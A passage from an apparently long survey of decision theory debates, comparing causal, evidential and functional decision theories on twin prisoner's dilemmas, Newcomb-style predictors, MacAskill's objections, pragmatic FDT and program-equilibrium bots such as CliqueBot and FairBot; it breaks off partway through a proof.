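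- Alice presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that F returns "defect". But arithmetic implies that F returns "cooperate", so her probabilities no longer respect logical implication. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that requires them to.
- The supposition concerns every place and time at which anyone computes the function. If Alice changes its value for this game, she needs to know whether its values for other problems stay the same. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

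Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by separating Alice's language from that of a theorist describing her beliefs. The theorist can use "not" and "and" in their ordinary logical sense, while Alice's words may mean something different under an impossible supposition. Her probabilities can then obey the usual laws as the theorist states them, even if she accepts a sentence that looks contradictory. On this approach, she evaluates a counterpossible by reinterpreting its terms and asking what would be true on the new interpretation. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because only some interpretations are reasonable, and the context determines which. Alice would still need a reason to prefer an interpretation on which Bob's program changes its output along with hers.

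Schwarz doesn't offer his supposition as a defence of cooperating, and he thinks FDT's advice in the twin case is insane, though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also offers another explanation of why cooperators tend to do well. An engineer who wants agents to cooperate can change what they care about without replacing CDT. Suppose Alice valued Bob's dollars as much as her own. Mutual cooperation would be worth 2,000,000 to her, mutual defection 2,000, and either mixed outcome 1,001,000. Cooperating would then be better whatever Bob did, and CDT would recommend it. This doesn't help an Alice who cares only about her own dollars, but it makes the success of cooperative agents weak evidence for FDT.

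### Which outcomes are impossible

Soares replies that causal decision theorists are the ones comparing impossible cases, and his table omits the outcome in which Alice defects and her twin cooperates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) makes the point with two identical deterministic agents. CDT holds one agent's act constant while changing the other's, because neither causes the other, but it ignores the logical connection between them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

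Schwarz denies that CDT requires anything of the kind. When a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines that her decision function returns "one box". She doesn't imagine that it returns "both boxes" and she takes one anyway. Schwarz thinks the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly involve no impossible propositions, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either.

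For Alice and her twin, CDT's imagined situation could be that their brains are alike until just before she chooses, when something small goes differently in hers, so she defects and he cooperates. This contradicts the stipulation that their choices match, but a stray cosmic ray could cause it. FDT's supposition is impossible in a stricter sense, because a cosmic ray could make a machine that computes the function F display the wrong answer but could not make F itself return "defect" at *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both theories involve impossible hypotheticals, and prefer FDT's because agents who use them get more of what they want.

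Soares gives an example meant to show why breaking a stipulation matters. An agent can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, and the problem stipulates that she will choose the bonk. The cookie sounds better, but taking it would make the description of the problem false, so Soares thinks the description doesn't tell her what she would get if she took it. Causal decision theorists answer that she would get the cookie, and whoever said she would choose the bonk would be wrong. They think about the twin case in the same way. The description tells Alice that the two choices will match, and they treat this as information about what will happen, not about what would happen if she chose differently.

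### Splitting the problem into accurate and inaccurate predictions

Soares argues that critics can't avoid the question of exact copies by pointing out that real predictors make mistakes. Any problem with a fallible predictor can be split into a case in which the prediction is accurate and a case in which it isn't. CDT, EDT and LDT agree about how to combine the cases and about what to do in the inaccurate one, he argues, so anyone who disagrees with LDT about the whole problem must disagree about the accurate case. In that case, it is contradictory to imagine that Alice defects and Bob has predicted that she will cooperate.

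Suppose Bob acts on a prediction that is right 90% of the time. If we weight the accurate case by 0.9 and the inaccurate one by 0.1, the expected payoff is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting, the same figures that EDT gave for AlienDT. So Alice should cooperate.

But a causal decision theorist accepts this method only if Alice's act has no influence on which case she is in. Suppose Bob is going to cooperate. He is then right if Alice cooperates and wrong if she defects, so her act influences whether he is right. To a causal decision theorist, Soares is making the same kind of mistake as the student who ignores how studying affects his chance of passing. The causal decision theorist would instead split the problem by what Bob does, and find that defecting is worth $1,000 more in either case.

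Soares anticipates this and replies that the predictor's accuracy isn't under the agent's control. But when Alice supposes a different act, either Bob's act or his accuracy as a predictor has to change. Causal and logical decision theorists disagree about which to hold fixed. The argument holds his accuracy fixed from the start, so it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

In his comments on the argument, Carlsmith suggested asking whether the prediction was sensitive to the agent's choice, rather than whether it was correct. Soares agreed that this is the better approach. Either Bob's prediction would have been different if Alice had chosen differently, or it would have been the same. Alice's act doesn't influence which of these is true, so even a causal decision theorist can split the problem this way. The first case corresponds to "match", and if the second is the only alternative, Alice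 should cooperate when the first has a probability above 0.001. But a causal decision theorist gives the first case a probability of zero, since Bob made his prediction before Alice chose, and splitting the problem this way provides no reason to change that probability.

The argument shows that a critic can't dismiss the twin case just because real copies and predictors are imperfect. She still has to decide how much of the problem to treat like the perfect case, and what to do in that case. Lewis's answer to the second question was to defect against an exact copy.

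### Determinism makes trouble for causal decision theory too

The fixed-input objection also applies to Alice. Bob's act is settled because his function and its input are settled, but if Alice's code is deterministic, her code and situation settle her act in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein begin from the problem that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one act, so any theory has to explain what would happen if the procedure selected a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the claim that an agent controls her decision function's output applies equally to the claim that a deterministic agent controls her act.

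*Decision-making under determinism*, another of Schwarz's essays, explains the difficulty for CDT. Alice can't affect the distant past or the laws of nature, so a causal decision theorist would like to hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together imply what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and also consider doing something else.

Elga turns this difficulty into a proof, using two hand-raising cases that closely follow earlier ones by Ahmed. Let L be the physics the agent bets on in the first case. Let H be the hypothesis that wins her the large prize in the second, namely that L and the state of the world in 1900 together imply that she raises her hand. People attracted to CDT want her to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second, for the small prize.

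Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for her probabilities on the supposition that she keeps it down. The proof, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out in full, comes down to this chain:

P↓(not L) ≥ P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H) ≥ P↑(L) > P↓(not L)

Raising her hand is the better bet on the physics only if P↑(L) is greater than P↓(not L). Keeping it down is better in the second case, however small the small prize is, only if P↓(H) is at least P↑(H). L and H together imply that she raises her hand, so if she keeps it down and H is true, L must be false. P↓(H) is therefore at most P↓(not L). L without H implies that she keeps it down, so if she raises it and L is true, H must be true. P↑(L) is therefore at most P↑(H). Together, these inequalities make P↓(not L) greater than itself, which is impossible.

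A causal decision theorist could avoid this problem by supposing that the agent keeps her hand down while L and H both remain true. But that combination is logically impossible, and critics object to FDT for using suppositions of this kind. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that he once suggested using impossible worlds to get the right answer in a bet on the laws, and that Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren have developed the idea. *Decision-making under determinism* finds a similar problem with approaches that imagine an intervention on the agent's act. If the imagined outcome combines the new act with the same laws and past, it contains a contradiction, and it isn't clear how to assign it a value.

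Causal decision theorists have offered other responses. Cian Dorr argues that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, although her act doesn't cause the difference. Schwarz objects that her act would then not bring about a good past, so it is hard to see why that past should count in the act's favour. He is tempted to say that the supposition is undefined in these cases and there is no fact about what she should do. Fusco rejects the assumption that the agent must evaluate both problems from the same starting probabilities. In the version of CDT Fusco uses, an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates and becomes more confident of what she will do.

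These cases weaken the objection that FDT relies on impossible suppositions, but they don't put the two theories on equal terms. CDT has difficulty when an agent bets on the laws of nature or the distant past, whereas FDT needs a counterpossible whenever an agent asks what would happen if her own function, held fixed, returned something else, even in a single game against Bob.

### A bet that loses money

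Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a more practical difficulty. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys therefore contains money with probability 0.25, and on average he loses $0.25:

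0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He can avoid the loss by buying nothing, and EDT and FDT both tell him to do so.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he assigns, before choosing, to the seller having predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. His choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, so he values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty.

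A further offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares find similar behaviour in Death in Damascus. The man values his survival at $1,000,000, and someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping Death. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so one of the two cities always seems to offer him at least an even chance without the coin. He declines it, although he knows that without it Death will find him wherever he goes.

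Oesterheld and Conitzer consider that a causal decision theorist could argue that the scenario is impossible or irrelevant, that buying a box is acceptable, or that CDT needs revising but two-boxing is still correct. The scenario is hard to dismiss as impossible, because the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she can predict which box he will buy with 55% accuracy, she can put $2.10 in the other box. He will then expect to gain at least $0.05 but will actually lose $0.055 on average. People are often that predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict him perfectly.

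The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to take, but CDT doesn't require him to, because it always rates at least one of the boxes as highly as the toss. If the seller can see him toss the coin and empties the boxes when he does, he will prefer to choose without it.

Schwarz answers in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the buyer should evaluate his options with the probabilities he has at the moment of choice, not those he had before deliberating. If he is about to buy either box, he thinks that box is probably empty, so he shouldn't buy it. But he can't settle on buying nothing either, because the seller has then probably filled both boxes. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than someone who follows EDT, and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

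This reply is weaker if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, as she could if she had his source code. The buyer then has no stable option. Schwarz thinks buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, but he could understand the view that rationality gives no advice here. A buyer who knew he was inclined to buy a box would then have reason to pay the $0.20.

A causal decision theorist who revises her theory to deal with the boxes can still defect against Bob. The buyer's best option changes as he becomes more confident about which one he will choose. But in Alice's game, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating under CDT, however confident she is that she will do either, so deliberating for longer doesn't change the advice.

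## Whether it matters why the two agents' choices match

Alice may know that Bob's choice usually matches hers without knowing why. If she follows causal decision theory, she defects under any explanation except that her choice causes Bob's. If she follows evidential decision theory, she needs only the probabilities of Bob's choices conditional on hers. If she follows functional decision theory, she needs to know why the choices match, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the other agent's conditional behaviour matters.

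Suppose Alice might face either of two Bobs, each of whom matches her choice 90% of the time, whether she cooperates or defects. The first computes her decision function, with occasional errors. The second shares a hidden gene with her that inclines its carriers towards the same choice. If "conditional behaviour" means how often Bob cooperates given each of Alice's choices, the two behave identically and she should treat them alike. Under EDT she does, but under FDT, in its published form, she cooperates with the first and defects against the second, because a gene doesn't compute her decision function.

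### From a match probability to a link probability

Let *q* be the probability that Bob's choice follows Alice's through a real link, so that it would change if hers did. Otherwise he chooses independently and cooperates with probability *c*. Then

V(cooperate) = 1,000,000(*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*)

V(defect) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*)*c*

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 1,000,000*q* − 1,000

In terms of the four response functions, *q* is the probability of "match" when Alice has ruled out "mismatch". The independent Bob's habits therefore don't affect the threshold, which is again 0.001.

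To get *q* from the match probability *r*, Alice has to know how Bob chooses when there is no link. If he then tosses a fair coin, he matches her half the time, so *r* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 and *q* = 2*r* − 1. A match probability of 0.9 gives *q* = 0.8 and an advantage of $799,000 for cooperating, the same as under EDT.

The theories diverge when a common cause accounts for some of the match between the agents' choices. In the table below, the common cause favours cooperating and defecting equally often, and Alice can't tell which choice it has inclined her towards. The link, where there is one, is logical rather than causal.

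| How Bob comes to match Alice 90% of the time | *q* | Gain from cooperating under EDT | Under FDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 80%, coin 20% | 0.8 | $799,000 | $799,000 | −$1,000 |
| Link 40%, common cause 40%, coin 20% | 0.4 | $799,000 | $399,000 | −$1,000 |
| Common cause 80%, coin 20% | 0 | $799,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The match probability is the same in every row, but under FDT Alice cooperates in the first two and defects in the last. A high match rate doesn't require a correlation. Two strangers who each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will make the same choice 90.5% of the time. Alice should then defect under all three theories.

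Alice needs *q*, but a record of how often Bob's choices have matched hers gives her only *r*. Facts about how Bob decides, including his source code, therefore matter again as evidence about *q*. EDT would better suit someone who wanted to ignore everything except the observed pattern of choices.

One participant in these debates guesses that logical correlation between human beings is minimal, and that LDT therefore gives them much the same advice as CDT. With Alice's payoffs, the advice would be similar only if "minimal" meant less than one chance in a thousand.

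### A predictor who goes by nationality

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most predictors are more like the Bob with the gene. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor might look only at nationality. She might instead know how the agent has behaved before, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. She doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm in any of these cases. She also doesn't have to be very accurate, since with the usual prizes an evidential decision theorist will take one box if she is right more than 50.05% of the time. On the natural reading of FDT, these are all mere statistical correlations, so the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill objects that one-boxing was supposed to be FDT's main attraction.

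MacAskill considers two ways FDT could still recommend one-boxing when the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm. FDT might require only a *similar* algorithm, but a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality isn't running a similar one either. Or her prediction might still depend subjunctively on the agent's choice. MacAskill replies that nobody can check this without an account of such dependence, which makes FDT "a promissory note". Abram Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill thinks this concedes too much, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

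Nationality is a poor example for his purpose. Suppose that half the players are Scottish and half English, that 90% of Scots take one box and 90% of the English take both, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody else. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, but only because most one-boxers are Scottish and most two-boxers are English. A Scot gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. An agent who knows that she is Scottish should take both boxes even under EDT, because her nationality screens off her choice from the prediction.

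The objection is stronger if the predictor uses something the agent can't observe in herself, such as a gene. The evidential decision theorist then takes one box and the functional decision theorist takes both. Someone who favours one-boxing because one-boxers get rich has no obvious reason to take both boxes in this case. Still, the two experiments on non-philosophers suggest that some people's intuitions depend on how the prediction is made.

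### Small steps from a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also asks at what point FDT's verdict would change if a predictor grew gradually more sophisticated. He begins with a physical process, such as a lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT tells the agent to take both boxes. Now suppose the lesion affects the box only through a person, who looks for the lesion and puts the money in if she sees that it will make the agent take one box. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to switch to one-boxing here, and he finds it arbitrary that a go-between should make so much difference. She might only partly understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. One could also leave her out and make the lesion gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, and at some step a tiny physical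 change would reverse FDT's advice.

A functional decision theorist needn't switch verdicts where MacAskill expects. A predictor who checks for the lesion and consults a list is responding to the lesion, and would fill the same boxes even if the agent's decision function had a different output. The verdict should change only if the predictor works out how a person with that lesion would decide, because her prediction then depends on the agent's decision function.

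Uncertainty also softens the jump. The advantage of cooperating with Bob, 1,000,000*q* − 1,000, rises smoothly with *q*, and the two acts are worth the same at the point where the advice changes. Every theory that compares expected utilities has thresholds like this. But if Alice knew every physical detail of each process in the series, and there were a sharp fact about which ones compute her function, *q* would go from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the advantage would go from −$1,000 to $999,000. To avoid this jump, FDT needs links that come in degrees, but it has no theory of such links.

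### Calculators with reversed signs

There may also be no definite fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If it marks a positive number there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how people interpret the display. Whether Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

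Philosophers usually explain physical computation by a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and several mappings can fit one system. MacAskill draws the strange consequence that some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the FDT algorithm. An agent who supposes that her algorithm returned something else would then also have to suppose a different economy and consider how much better or worse it was.

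The reversed signs themselves are a minor problem. Suppose Bob runs a copy of Alice's program and does the opposite of what it returns. Alice doesn't have to settle whether this counts as the same algorithm. If there is a link, he defects when she cooperates and cooperates when she defects, so she should defect and collect $1,001,000. She needs to know that the link exists and whether his choice matches or reverses hers, and a difference in notation doesn't prevent someone who sees what Bob does from learning both. The economy is a harder case, because there the interpretation has to establish that there is a link at all.

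### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, nobody doubts that the agent's choice is linked to the simulation's. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs her $100. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

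Under FDT, the agent takes the box on the left. An agent with that policy pays nothing and almost never meets the bomb, while the opposite policy almost always costs $100. Going left therefore has the lower expected cost unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill replies that she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. Under both CDT and EDT, she takes the box on the right.

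Demski answered that a decision problem should come with some way of reliably putting agents into it. Going left is the best policy under the probabilities that procedure gives. MacAskill isn't persuaded by judging an agent on how well she does in worlds she isn't in. Another reader noticed that the problem doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one knows that this is the predictor's one mistake, and even an updateless agent should pay the $100. The disagreement remains only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

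This is a serious problem for anyone who judges policies without updating on what she has seen. It is less relevant to the two Bobs, because an agent who followed updateless EDT would also go left and burn, even though she doesn't distinguish real links from other correlations.

MacAskill himself proposes applying CDT to acts and, separately, to the kind of person it is best to be. Defecting can then be the right act even when it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. On this view, the reason for a match matters only if Alice's character affects how others behave.

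### Agents who are nearly alike

The dispute revived in June 2026 when the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asked about agents who are similar but not identical. The blogger asks whether, if one man's algorithm returned a different output, his brother's algorithm or that of an almost exact copy would too. Any answer would be a counterpossible, and Bentham's Bulldog can't see what could make it correct. Since predictors hardly ever run an exact simulation, the blogger concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem.

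Bentham's Bulldog considers two repairs. The first is to ask what Alice would *expect* if she learned that her algorithm cooperates. That question has a clear answer, but relying on it turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which takes one box when the predictor relies on a gene and doesn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The second repair is to count only what her output indicates about other algorithms, which excludes the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a case in which an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, both damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so she again doesn't smoke.

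A functional decision theorist therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant likenesses, such as two people making similar jokes, and isn't just the correlation between their decisions. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a measure exists. The proposal that Alice share a node with a near-copy had the same difficulty.

For near-copies, the demand is fair. The claim that FDT is silent everywhere goes further than it should, because Yudkowsky and Soares do specify what happens when Bob computes exactly the same function on the same input. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog showed how an agent might sometimes prove that there is a link without measuring similarity. Suppose Alice's program sits in a red room and Bob's in a blue one. His is written in a language identical to hers except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The reader's reasoning goes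 like this:

1. Assume that Alice's program cooperates in the red room, and consider the full record of the computation that led it to do so.
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is still a legitimate computation, so the program also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so Bob's program cooperates as well.
4. The same steps show that if Alice's program defects, so does Bob's. Cooperating is therefore better.

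The proof depends on the second step, which works only if nothing in the computation treats red and blue differently. Alice can't be sure of that without knowing how the program works. The proof also gives her no guidance if Bob's program is merely similar to hers.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a thousand identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everyone who didn't volunteer receives $1,000,000. The agents are deterministic and see the same things, so they all make the same choice, and none of them should volunteer. Then each agent learns her own serial number. If she considers a different output only for the number she observed, loops thinks she will probably treat the others' choices as independent of hers, so nobody volunteers. If she chooses a policy for all the serial numbers, the agents can arrange for exactly one of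 them to pay. But there are a thousand equally good policies of this kind, and the agents have to settle on the same one. Agents who all follow FDT could fail to do so because their programs break ties differently.

Other critics question even the exact case. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) considers supposing that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, returned a value it doesn't return. If a machine halts, ordinary arithmetic can prove what it returns, so each such supposition contradicts a theorem. jessicata argues that no such counterfactuals exist and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. If jessicata is right, *q* has a value for exact twins only because someone stipulated it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT's verdicts but leaves logical counterfactuals to people who know more about them.

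Bentham's Bulldog also objects that FDT would give different advice depending on whether the predictor that filled the boxes read a gene or ran a simulation, even if both methods always gave the same predictions, including the same mistakes. A reader replied that if the simulation goes wrong exactly when people act against their gene, it is tracking the gene and not the decision, so a functional decision theorist takes both boxes either way.

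This reply is right if "always" includes cases that don't occur. If two predictors would agree whatever the agent's function returned, they have the same response function, and FDT treats them alike. If they agree only in the cases that arise, they may differ in what they would have predicted had the function returned something else. The case for FDT as a separate theory depends entirely on that difference, which EDT's defenders see no reason to care about.

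### Pragmatic FDT

A few days later, a published academic decision theorist replied with a version called pragmatic FDT. It drops the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent asks instead whether she can find and check a correspondence between her own decision process and some other process. A correspondence pairs the inputs of one with the inputs of the other, and does the same for outputs, so that paired inputs lead to paired outputs. She then decides in four steps:

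1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it. This is the baseline.
2. Search for correspondences that are likely to be real.
3. For each one, find the best rule for her own behaviour, on the assumption that choosing it also sets the corresponding behaviour elsewhere. Weight the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and use the causal picture for the remaining probability.
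4. If the best result beats the baseline, act on it. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

The foreign calculator then poses no difficulty, because the two machines correspond when each input is paired with itself and each output with its negative, whatever anyone means by the minus sign.

The author ranks the ways of checking a correspondence roughly from the most certain to the least. Exact copies and faithful simulations hardly need checking. The same code on two machines should give the same results unless, for example, one has a hardware fault. Different code can do the same task, as two methods of sorting a list do. A correspondence may cover only the decision at hand. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but to nothing else. If the agent can't look inside the other process, she can feed it many inputs and try hard to find one where its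 output differs from her own. With a supposed predictor, she can check its track record and run randomised trials to rule out success that comes from a superficial correlation.

These checks determine what the agent does with each kind of predictor. If the predictor simulates her, she takes one box. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, though, she takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality. She takes both if the predictor reads a gene, even one that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, because she can't construct a correspondence in which her decision sets her gene. She also takes both if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on instinct.

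The author agrees with MacAskill that there are sudden jumps, and adds that there can be several, wherever a usable correspondence appears or disappears. The third step also weights each correspondence by its probability, so the change is gradual for an agent who is unsure. On the US economy, the author replies that nobody has proposed a correspondence between it and a person's brain that the person could exploit. This doesn't refute the claim that many such mappings exist, but it is enough for practical purposes, because an agent can't act on a mapping she can't identify.

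This only partly answers Bentham's Bulldog. For a near-copy, the agent no longer asks whether his function would change with hers, but estimates the probability that the two correspond in this particular game, which gives her a way to estimate *q*. But the third step assumes that choosing her own behaviour sets his whenever the correspondence is real, and the critics dispute this. The author excludes the gene because, to count it, we would have to see it change with the agent's decision, but nobody sees a finished simulation change with the decision either. A randomised trial could separate the two cases by training some people to take one box and others to take both, before the prediction, and then checking whether the predictions followed the training. They would for the simulator but not for the gene. A causal decision theorist would accept that result, since the training came before the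 prediction, but would still take both boxes afterwards.

The first step causes a further problem. Let *q* be the probability that Bob corresponds to Alice, and *c* the probability of his cooperating on the causal picture. Acting on the correspondence is worth 1,000,000(*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*), and the baseline is worth 1,000,000*c* + 1,000. Alice therefore cooperates only if

*q*(1 − *c*) > 0.001

If she expects Bob to defect, *c* is 0 and the threshold for *q* is 0.001, as before. The author seems to assume this when remarking that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. But suppose Bob is an exact copy and she is 99.95% confident that he will cooperate. The baseline is then worth $1,000,500, which is more than the $1,000,000 she would get from mutual cooperation, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each of them gets $1,000. Letting the correspondence affect the value of defecting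 as well fixes this, because it restores the advantage of 1,000,000*q* − 1,000.

Pragmatic FDT moves much of the work from choosing an action to describing the situation. A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) similarly suggested that people's decision theories aren't wrong but can't correctly formalise problems with very good predictors. Once the description includes the link between the agents' choices, game theorists should be able to find the right answer by their usual methods.

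### Correlations that survive a change of source code

A 2020 defence of FDT offers a simpler test for separating real links from mere correlations. The test supposes that someone can choose the source code an agent will run. A prediction depends on the agent, in the relevant sense, to the extent that it relies on correlations that this choice can't break.

The defence applies the test to eye colour. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box and 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and that the predictor looks only at eyes. A designer could give a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes, and the predictor would still fill the opaque one. The correlation breaks, so the agent should take both. If the predictor has instead watched the agent in earlier Newcomb problems, different code would have produced different behaviour in those problems and so a different prediction. Of MacAskill's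 examples, past conduct therefore passes the test and nationality fails it, although nobody runs the agent's algorithm in either case. One reader thought that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers past conduct, because that conduct depends on the same decision procedure. On either account, the agent takes one box even if she remembers her record perfectly. Under EDT, she would take both, because her memory would screen off her choice from a prediction based only on that record.

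The test doesn't need a definition of "same algorithm" or a measure of similarity, so it avoids the problem of reversed signs and doesn't have to supply much of what Bentham's Bulldog asks for. It also doesn't require supposing anything impossible. But it has the same trouble with twins as the *de dicto* reading of "my algorithm". If a designer changes Alice's code and not Bob's, their choices stop matching, so the test classifies the most familiar example of subjunctive dependence as a mere correlation.

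| Why Bob's choice matches Alice's | EDT | Pragmatic FDT, with the baseline repaired | Surviving-correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He simulates her decision** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **He goes by her nationality, which she knows** | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **He goes by a gene she can't detect** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **He is an exact copy with code of his own** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

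One could still handle the twin case by supposing that the designer must give both agents the same program. This requires specifying which agents the designer's choice covers. Exact copies are obvious candidates, but if near-copies are covered too, the question of how similar they must be returns.

A logical decision theorist objected to the test's starting point, because an LDT agent doesn't choose her code. The objector imagined a being called Alpha, who rewards only agents whose code picks whatever comes first in the alphabet, and punishes those who make the same choice by another method. An agent choosing her own code would want the alphabetical code, but the objector regards it as useful but irrational. Alpha's response depends on the code itself, so the argument that only behaviour matters doesn't apply to this game.

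## How behaviour can be known without reading the code

Against most opponents other than Alpha, Alice needs to know only the response function, but she still has to find out what it is. In April 2012, readers argued about how she could do this in the comments on the third part of *Decision Theories*, a series of essays about a tournament between computer programs. One reader thought nobody could use timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, without the opponent's source code, so he wanted to rename it "telepathic" decision theory.

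The reply was that an agent needs to know only that her opponent will do B if she does A, which is less than knowing what he will do. The first reader asked how she could learn this. The answer was that the opponent works out his act from her code, which makes his act depend on hers. That explains where the dependence comes from, but one player is still reading the other's code. Participants also suggested that any means of inferring the opponent's thinking would do. They conceded that existing models required players to know an unreasonable amount about each other, though perhaps the fault was in the models rather than the theory.

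Most of those models are program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it chooses. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents. They study it as the extreme case of the partial information that agents normally have about each other.

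### Cooperating only with identical text

The oldest cooperative program, from the 1980s, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets $1,000,000. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most $1,000. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which game theorists call a program equilibrium.

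CliqueBot can compare programs without analysing what they do, but the players have to agree on every character. In *49*, a podcast interview on program games by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would prevent cooperation. So would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two of the program's inventors, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, wrote it in different formal languages, so their versions would have defected against each other.

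CliqueBot can defect against a program with the same decision function. Suppose Alice submits a program that stores the text of Bob's CliqueBot, cooperates with that text and defects against everything else. Her program and Bob's would make the same choice against every possible opponent. But their texts differ, so when they play each other, Bob's defects while hers cooperates, and she gets nothing. To predict what Bob's program will do, she would need to know how it responds to each text she could submit, not just to each act. As with Alpha, her code affects the outcome independently of her behaviour.

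### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot to respond to another program's behaviour rather than the wording of its code. FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

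Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's.

1. If A is provable, Bob's program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
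2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
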